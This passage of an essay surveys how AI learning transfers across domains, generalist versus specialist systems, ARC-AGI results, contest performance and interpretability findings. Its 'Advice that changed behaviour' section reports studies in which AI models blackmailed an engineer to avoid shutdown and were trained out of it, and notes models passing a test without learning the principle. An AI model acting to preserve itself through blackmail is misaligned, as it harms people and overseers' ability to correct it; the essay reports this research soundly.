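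Some of the losses may have a similar cause. The model that learned by imitation scored 2.3 on a test of spotting false statements, where random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time. It had probably stopped answering in the expected way, which is a fault, but a different one from forgetting what is true.

Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' word choices. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used logical words such as "but" and "so". Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the mathematics. This makes sense because a model that imitates has to copy all its teacher's habits, whereas a model rewarded for correct answers can keep its own way of writing and change only what affects the answer.

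### Six kinds of reasoning

Mathematics might be an unusually good or bad subject to learn from. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it). They trained each copy of the same model on 3,000 problems from a single domain, then tested it on all six.

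Training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science. It hardly helped with logic, simulation and tables, which improved much only when the training included them. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped with easy problems but did much less for the hardest ones.

Transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other, which would be surprising if it depended only on how similar two domains are. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and practice on almost any kind of reasoning made the model better at using that knowledge. The data contained far fewer logic puzzles, so the model had less relevant knowledge to use on them.

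Other experiments, cited by Cheng and colleagues, support this explanation. Models from the same family got better at mathematics even when they received random rewards in training. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

Their own test supports this. They counted how many problems a model solved on a single attempt, which is the usual measure, and how many it solved in at least one of many attempts. On a hard mathematics competition, their trained 7-billion-weight model beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up when each had 64 attempts per problem. Training had made the model more likely to find, on any one attempt, solutions that it could already find given many. On "zebra puzzles", which involve working out from a list of clues who lives in which house, the trained model could solve puzzles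 that the untrained one could not, but it had practised on such puzzles.

When training on tables raises a model's mathematics score, the model may not have learned any mathematics from the tables. This hardly matters to a user, but it matters a lot to the argument about intelligence, because it would mean that most of the model's breadth comes from pretraining and that later training in a narrow domain makes that breadth easier to use. A model without the relevant pretraining would gain much less.

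Cheng and colleagues also trained one copy on all six domains together. It did about as well in each domain as the copy trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better, which is good news for anyone building a single system for many purposes. However, the mixture included 3,000 problems from each domain, so the result mostly shows that one network can hold several skills, rather than that learning one skill helps with another.

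The same team found clear negative transfer when they changed the difficulty of the mathematics problems. A model trained mainly on hard problems scored 21.7 on the competition, compared with 15.8 for one trained on a mixture. But its score on a test of simple programming fell from 82.3 to 73.1, and its score on one of two table-reading tests fell by three points. Developers who aim for the best score in one domain may therefore weaken the model in others without noticing.

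### Advice that changed behaviour

Conduct learned in one domain can carry over to another, as skills can. In earlier tests, Anthropic's researchers gave AI models a goal in an invented scenario and an unethical way to achieve it. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved 22% of the time across three such scenarios.

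The team trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the team rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as many examples, it fell to about 1%.

They then tried training the model on conversations much less similar to the test, in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful reply. The assistant is never tempted and only talks, whereas in the test the model could use software tools. This training worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples but used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

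The team also ran automated audits for bad behaviour in many other situations. The model that had learned from giving advice did best overall in these audits. Practice on test-like cases improved the test score without a corresponding improvement in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

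The benefit depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had revised each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as without any training. The model had to see good reasons, not just talk about ethics, and those reasons applied in the test as well as in the conversations.

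Transfer between chatting about a copyright dispute and finding compromising emails is far if we compare the situations, which look nothing alike, but near if we compare the principles. The experiment shows that a model can learn a principle from one kind of situation and apply it in another, but can also learn to pass a test without learning the principle.

### Puzzles made to be new

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to consist of problems unlike anything in a model's training. Each puzzle has its own rule, so whatever helps a system solve it must come from something other than practice with that rule.

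A puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to let the blocks fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that children have all the necessary knowledge by about age four, and that two people who tried the private test puzzles got 97% and 98% right.

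ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format of the first version but combines several rules in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, can press a few keys or click on a square, and must work out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the first.

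They also checked that the games differed. If one program that could play both games was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, they considered the games too similar. This test is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

The score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. A system that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly even if it finishes. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so it measures how efficiently a player uses experience, not computing power.

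The early results in the table below come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, and the 2025 result for Claude comes from ARC Prize. The spring and summer 2026 scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

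| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
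| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from a standard set-up in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%. In ARC Prize's analysis of a run with preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

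### Whether developers trained for the test

The designers of ARC-AGI think that models were trained, deliberately or by accident, on puzzles similar to those in the benchmark's first two versions. A model can even generate its own training puzzles, solve them and keep the solutions that pass an automatic check.

Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, which people conventionally draw in colour, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers by these colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Gemini 3 had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. This does not prove that it had practised on the puzzles, because it could have learned the colour code from articles about them, but it does show that the format was not new to the model.

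A second reason for caution is that a system can score respectably on a test of general intelligence without being general. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of a language model's, that scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second. It had no pretraining on text and could only solve puzzles like those in the test.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) explains the logic behind both examples. A system can pass a test using a method that works only on that test or one that works on many, and we can't tell which from the score. He is right about any single score, but a system using the broader method should do better on unfamiliar tests, so a series of them can distinguish the two methods.

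At first, results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show that models' skill at grid puzzles did not carry over to games. Models that had improved rapidly on the puzzles scored below 1% on the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that, in May 2026, these leading models still scored only 0.43% and 0.18% respectively.

Part of the failure arose because models in the standard set-up lost most of their earlier reasoning between moves, which would handicap a person too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such general settings as fair, but not software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

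Zeng and colleagues went further and wrote software that makes a model work like a physicist. The model writes down the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. On the public games, Claude models scored 99% with this software and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, up from Sol's 13% in the standard set-up. The team did not change any of the models' weights, so the models could already reason well enough to play. They lacked a way of organising the work, which human engineers supplied. By Chollet's rule this doesn't count as the model's own achievement, but it shows that the low scores in spring were poor evidence that the models' reasoning was narrow.

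GPT-6 Astra needed less help. In the standard set-up, it invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and kept its notes in that shorthand. Contest entries that use openly available models work similarly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games, so everything it learned about a particular game was in its notes.

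OpenAI may still have trained GPT-6 on thousands of games it made itself. That practice would weaken the result but not make it worthless. Because the private games had new rules, practice could only have made the model better at working out rules, which is a fairly general skill, and could not have taught it the answers. Under Chollet's formula, however, the practice would lower the model's measured efficiency.

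ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite way to win. The organisation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### When transfer happens

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share "identical elements". Their idea fits the machine experiments well if the elements include methods and principles as well as facts. Checking each step of a calculation is useful in programming too, and a good reason for honesty applies to an assistant both when it is under pressure and when it is giving advice. Their idea also explains why chess lessons help so little with algebra, and why a network trained on chess doesn't help with Go.

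Even when two domains share an element, learning transfers only if the learner picks out that element. Examples of good behaviour can fit a narrow lesson, such as "don't blackmail engineers", or a broader one, such as "don't abuse a position of trust". The lesson a model draws depends partly on what it has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they were meant to have, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. Explanations and varied examples help a model learn the broader lesson by ruling out narrower ones.

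The model must also already know something about the target domain, which is why training in other domains improved performance in mathematics but not on logic puzzles. And the training must preserve the model's other abilities, which reinforcement learning did better than imitation in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

Research on chess masters and memory training suggests that human reasoning depends on prior knowledge, as AI's does. A good doctor can reason badly about tax law, and a physicist who moves into biology usually spends years learning the facts before doing anything useful. Chollet and colleagues, by contrast, regard this dependence as a defect peculiar to AI, and write that human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge". People do seem to need far fewer examples than AI before they can reason about something new, so the two differ in how much they depend on prior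 knowledge.

If transfer depends on shared elements, pretraining gives language models an advantage over any human specialist, because a model trained on text about almost every subject will already have many of the elements a new task requires. In that case, Pinker's premise is wrong for much of what people write about and do at a desk, though it may still hold for skills that seldom appear in text, such as handling a frightened horse. Like most benchmarks, these experiments also provide little evidence about open-ended work.

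## Generalist systems against specialists

Even if learning carries over between domains, a broad system may be worse at each job than a system built for that job alone. People who expected AI to become very capable have long disagreed about whether broad or specialized systems would lead.

Sutton (2019), a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, backs general methods in *The Bitter Lesson*. He thinks AI researchers have repeated the same mistake for 70 years. They build their own understanding of a domain into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that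 did much more calculation. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

Others expected capable AI to consist of many narrow parts. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of AI, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the architecture of thinking might make one AI far better at nearly everything within weeks. Hanson replied that minds owe their abilities mainly to content, the vast number of particular things they know. He had praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. In his 2011 summary, Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, he adds that very widely useful innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

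Hanson was right that capable systems would need enormous amounts of content and computing power. But language models learned their content from text, and they work far better than Cyc ever did.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a more flexible version of the many-parts view. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, each focused on a task, with no single mind in charge. One service would develop new ones. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". A single language model now provides many of the services he had in mind, such as translation, programming and answering medical questions.

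### Domain knowledge and domain focus

People often quote the bitter lesson against specialised AI, but it applies only to what designers build in. *Domain knowledge* in the design consists of facts and rules about a domain that engineers put in by hand. *Domain focus* in the training means that the system practises on one domain only. A system can have either without the other:

| | One domain | Many domains |
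|---|---|---|
| **Much built-in knowledge** | Deep Blue | Cyc |
| **Little built-in knowledge** | AlphaZero | Language models |

AlphaZero, which learned each board game from the rules alone, closely follows the advice in Sutton's "bitter lesson" but is still extremely narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore consistent when they accept the bitter lesson and still recommend specialists.

Sutton's chess example is also less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue won largely by searching, but it evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, which its engineers tuned with help from grandmasters.

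### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, gives partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered a specialised system in 2024, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a later model.

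The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI gave it extra reinforcement learning on programming and a hand-designed contest strategy. The engineers split each problem into its easier versions and had the model write 10,000 solutions for each. They grouped solutions that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups by a formula tuned on earlier contests, and submitted the best, starting with the hardest version.

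The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such strategy. It received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 solutions to it, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. Codeforces, in the table, is a programming contest website that rates competitors the way chess federations rate players.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
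|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, solutions chosen without the full strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The hand-made strategy added 57 points at the IOI, and changing the model added another 183, bringing the total high enough for a gold medal. El-Kishky and colleagues also found that o3 had learned part of the strategy on its own. When it couldn't easily check an answer, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two programs' outputs.

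This is the pattern Sutton describes, but the comparison isn't controlled. o3 had much more training than o1-ioi, so the scores don't show how well a model with o3's training would have done with a strategy added. They also don't show that o3 lacked domain focus, since programming may have been a large part of its reinforcement learning.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, come closer to measuring the effect of specialisation. They trained two of Nvidia's language models on solutions to contest problems and tested them on the 2025 IOI problems, with a single attempt. The small model's score rose from 21.7% of the available points to 48.5%. The large model had less contest training, and its score rose only from 45.5% to 50.7%. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose Chinese model that the team had not trained,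 scored 66.0%. When the team trained the large model on GLM-5.2's solutions, it reached 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's score.

Specializing did make the model cheaper to run. The small model uses 3 billion weights for each word it produces, and the large one uses 55 billion, so the small one needs about an eighteenth of the computation per word. After contest training, it slightly outscored the large model without that training on the IOI problems and came close on two other tests. At least in this case, breadth was more of a disadvantage in running costs than in the best score a model could reach.

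A well-designed procedure for using the model still improved the score a lot. Ficek and colleagues had their models write 200 solutions, submit ten that differed from one another, study the scores and try again, for five rounds. This raised the large model's score from 304 to 502 out of 600. At IOI 2026, a version with further adaptations scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. Without those adaptations, the average was 521.72. Engineers designed the procedure, but it contains little knowledge of programming and is mostly search, which Sutton recommends.

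### From olympiad problems to open ones

Specialist systems led in mathematics for a while. Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as the proof-checking language Lean. The systems took up to three days and solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 out of 42 points.

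A year later the company entered a version of Gemini, its general language model. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and scored 35 points within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session. OpenAI's model got the same score.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
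| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 | 35 |
| Language of the proofs | Formal | English |
| Time | Two to three days | Within the contest's limit |

The systems in the table are neither purely specialist nor purely generalist. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, so it relied partly on general pretraining. A member of the Gemini team told Axios, in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), that the model was "very close to the main Gemini model". But Luong and Lockhart also mention extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to consult, and hints about IMO problems in the instructions.

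OpenAI made a stronger claim. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, quotes a post in which the researcher Alexander Wei wrote that his team had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". But in an interview with Scientific American, Wei described a "mad dash" to prepare, and a colleague said they had pushed specifically for the IMO.

The best evidence for OpenAI's claim comes from later programming contests. The Decoder reports that the company entered a group of general models in the 2025 IOI, without training any for it, and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. The strongest model in the group was the one from the IMO, so preparing for the IMO had evidently not limited it to mathematics. In September, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams, where the best human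 team solved 11. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), they again had no contest-specific training and no special procedure for choosing answers.

By 2026, olympiad scores no longer distinguished generalist systems from specialists. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that an investor gave that year's problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, a start-up that works only on mathematics. All four got full marks.

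Research mathematics is a harder test, and general models now lead there too. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no software for searching through proof strategies. In the summer, the company published ten more results. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that they came from an early version of Astra, which OpenAI was developing as its next major model.

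In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an "internal frontier model". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems, spread over most areas of mathematics. Each took roughly as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chat service. According to the company, almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

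These details make it unlikely that the models relied on hand-made strategies for each problem, although Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. The models were therefore general-purpose in the sense that the company didn't build a separate system for mathematics. But OpenAI hasn't said what share of the models' reinforcement learning was mathematical, and it may have been large. The results show that a broad system can lead a domain, but not that it could do so without a lot of focused training.

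### Where specialists still lead

Specialised programs remain the best chess players. Stockfish, one of the strongest, examines millions of positions a second. In 2023 its developers deleted its hand-written rules for judging positions and left the job to a small neural network trained only on chess, so the program still focuses on one domain but relies less on knowledge written in by people.

AlphaFold has developed in a similar way. The 2020 version compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and its design included assumptions about geometry. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, relies less on that comparison and has no built-in rule for how rotation affects a shape. It also covers more kinds of molecules, including DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. In its developers' tests, it predicted how small molecules attach to proteins more accurately than standard programs made for that purpose.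 Breadth helped within a family of related problems, but AlphaFold 3 still can't do tasks outside it, such as writing a letter.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used Google DeepMind's hurricane model since 2025. The model learned from decades of global weather records and data on nearly 5,000 past storms, and its designers did not program in the equations of air flow that conventional forecasts depend on. It produces 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. In the developers' tests, its five-day forecasts placed storms about 140 kilometres closer to their true positions than a leading conventional model did. Like AlphaFold, it is a specialist more because of its data and task than because of any theory its designers built in.

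| Domain | Form of the problem | What a good answer requires | Leading kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions on a board | Millions of quick judgements | Specialised engine |
| Protein shapes | Sequences and coordinates | Thousands of precise numbers | Specialised network |
| Hurricane tracks | Wind, pressure and temperature on a grid | Many complete forecasts | Specialised network |
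| Programming contests | Words and code | A long chain of reasoning | Language model |
| Mathematics | Words and symbols | A long chain of reasoning | Language model |

The kind of training data explains much of the results in the table. Text contains a lot about proofs and programs, and skill at one helps with the other. It contains very little about the position of each atom in a protein, so pretraining on text helps a language model only a little there.

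Speed matters too. Suppose a chess engine's small network needs 100,000 multiplications to judge a position, and a large language model needs 100 billion to produce one word. The engine can judge a million positions with the computation the language model uses for a single word. The language model would need extremely good judgement to make up for that.

The advantage of specialists depends more on the number of options at each step than on whether the task can be simulated exactly. The rules of chess let an engine practise without limit, but a computer can also run code or check a proof in Lean exactly, and developers use this to train language models. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so an engine can try them all, whereas the next line of a proof could be almost anything, and it takes wide knowledge to think of the few lines worth trying.

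A domain therefore suits a generalist when people can state its problems in words or code, when it shares methods with many other domains, and when a few good ideas matter more than a huge number of quick judgements. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of domains, and nobody has tested it by spending as much on a general model of weather or proteins as companies spend on language models.

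### When a general model uses a specialist tool

Many systems now combine generalist and specialist parts. A language model can play better chess than any person by running the chess engine Stockfish and reporting its best move. This is hardly evidence of general intelligence, because a child with a phone could do the same. The chess skill is in Stockfish, as testing the model without the engine would show.

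In less artificial cases, the language model and the specialist tool share the credit. A language model that helps to design a drug might choose which proteins to study, run AlphaFold on them, flag an implausible result and suggest an experiment. AlphaFold predicts the proteins' shapes but can't do the rest. People who favour specialists may credit the shape prediction, while others may credit the choices around it. Researchers can check how much the tool contributed by giving it to a weaker model. If that model does equally well, the success came from the tool.

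The generalist side has a better claim when the model builds the tool. Each checking program that o3 wrote was useless for any other problem, but nobody had designed these programs for o3. In Chollet's terms, they were skill programs, and o3 was the system that produced them. Such cases also fit Drexler's view, since by general intelligence he meant a system that makes services on demand. The programs are still gadgets, as Pinker could point out, but a better model would make better gadgets in many domains at once, which his argument gives no reason to expect.

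The difference between calling tools and building them matters for forecasting. A model that can build tools is not limited to tasks for which people have already built them, but it still needs the materials, such as data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists spent decades measuring in laboratories, and no amount of programming skill would have replaced those measurements.

### Proteins and laundry

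Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we should use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. They say an AI that did both would probably do each worse than a specialist, because resources are limited and training on one task can interfere with another.

Whether they are right depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose that ten tasks each take 100 units of training, and that 60 of those units go on things all ten need, such as reading and planning. Ten separate specialists cost 1,000 units. One generalist learns the shared part once and costs

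60 + 10 × 40 = 460.

With the full 1,000 units, the generalist could devote 94 to the special part of each task, compared with a specialist's 40. If the tasks share nothing, the generalist also needs 1,000 units and gains nothing, and any interference between tasks makes it worse. Mathematics and programming overlap, but proteins and laundry share almost nothing, so the pair Goldfeder and colleagues chose favors their argument.

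Their argument works best when the specialist has the same budget as the whole generalist. If all 1,000 units went to one task, the result should beat the generalist at it. But few single tasks attract as much money as a model a company can sell to everyone. A specialist with a small budget may lose to a generalist with a huge one, as Nvidia's contest-trained models lost to GLM-5.2.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one AI might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. Many large language models already use only some of their weights for each word, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialisation. On that reading, either result, a win or a loss for the generalist, would confirm their view equally. This makes the claim harder to refute but much less useful to a forecaster, who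 mainly wants to know whether one system will be able to do both jobs.

Robots that fold laundry already combine the two approaches. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated one that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them. Its engineers started with a general model that had learned from pictures and text, trained it on many robot tasks, and fine-tuned it for laundry. The general model helped the robot recognise a shirt and follow an instruction, while a separate set of weights specialised in controlling its arms.

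## What trained networks contain

Pinker has always asked for a description of mechanisms instead of a quantity called intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a generalist AI may contain specialists. Researchers can look for such mechanisms and specialists inside a language model. They can read every number the network computes, change any of those numbers and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a brain.

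Researchers usually study a trained network much as they would study brain damage. They switch off part of it, or replace that part's output with the output it gave for a different question, and see which answers change. The parts that a task depends on make up its *circuit*. In a transformer, these are mainly attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and blocks of simple units called neurons, which process each word separately. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second network to re-describe the neurons' activity as a much larger set of *features*, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a closing bracket.

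### A bag of heuristics

Children learn one procedure for subtraction and apply it to any pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models and didn't find one.

Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. In Llama3-8B, one of the models, one neuron responds strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other simple patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 gets the most support from all of them combined. For instance, if one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 satisfies all three.

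Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to do the sums. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that rule covered, and by less on other sums. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

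The finding has limits. The researchers chose the list of rules, so the network may divide the work differently. Llama3-8B also represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children do. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes single digits might use another method. A follow-up, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), again finds rules of thumb but notes that the same model may also calculate exactly.

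The pieces in the bag of heuristics are far smaller than the mechanisms Pinker has in mind, although the bag looks at first like what he would expect. About 55% of the important neurons for each operation also matter for at least one of the other three, so even subtraction doesn't have a fully separate mechanism.

### How separate skills can produce smooth progress

If a network consisted of many small skills, we might expect it to improve in jolts. In fact the average error of language models falls smoothly as developers add weights and data, which makes it look as though one underlying quantity were growing. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show that separate skills could produce the same smooth curve. Their model has four assumptions:

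1. Knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum may be a fact or a skill.
2. Some are useful more often than others. If we rank them from commonest to rarest, the share of predictions that need the *k*-th is proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.
3. Networks learn the commonest first, so a bigger network has everything a smaller one has, plus some rarer skills.
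4. A prediction has an average error of *a* if the network has the skill it needs, and a larger error of *b* if not.

After *n* skills, the average error is therefore

*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of predictions that need a skill ranked after *n*).

To find that share, we add up *k*^(−(α+1)) for every *k* above *n*. The sum is close to the area under the curve from *n* onwards, which is *n*^(−α) ÷ α. The avoidable part of the error therefore falls roughly as *n*^(−α). With α = 1, the numbers are:

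| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 0.8% |

Each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the remaining avoidable error, and learning the 57th skill would make no visible difference on a graph. Real models improve much more slowly. For Pythia, a family of open models built for research, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, so by the formula ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the avoidable error. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, ten times as many weights would have the same effect.

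They tested the idea on small networks with 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. The error on each task stayed level and then dropped sharply, at a different point for each task, while the average error across tasks fell smoothly. This shows the explanation can work, but the researchers had built the separate tasks in themselves.

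The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that depended on the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of predictions that continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the difference is within the uncertainty, which is at least 0.2. However, most individual predictions improved at several model sizes instead of at one. The team explains this by supposing that most predictions draw on many skills, and acknowledges that discreteness is probably its riskiest assumption. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills but has them learned one after another, and it too produces smooth curves. The shape of the curve alone is therefore poor evidence about what a network contains.

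So the smooth trend Alexander relies on could come from thousands of unrelated skills. That doesn't support Pinker's argument, because in the quantization model a bigger network still gets better at law, cookery and French at the same time. But the model does imply a limit that matters for forecasting. A skill needed a tenth as often in the training data takes about ten times as much data to learn, and one that is never needed there isn't learned at all, unless the network can put it together from skills it already has.

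### Parts that serve many purposes

Whether a network can do that depends on whether its parts work outside the setting in which it learned them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the model answers 95. Two crude rules can thus combine into an exact method, so a bag of heuristics may be closer to an algorithm than the term suggests.

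The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of business costs and in an astronomer's log, where the model had to work out the minute a measurement would end.

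This mechanism does a very narrow job but is useful across many domains and specific to none, rather like the number system that Barrett and Kurzban would count as a module. Pinker's argument needs parts that are narrow both in what they do and in where they are useful.

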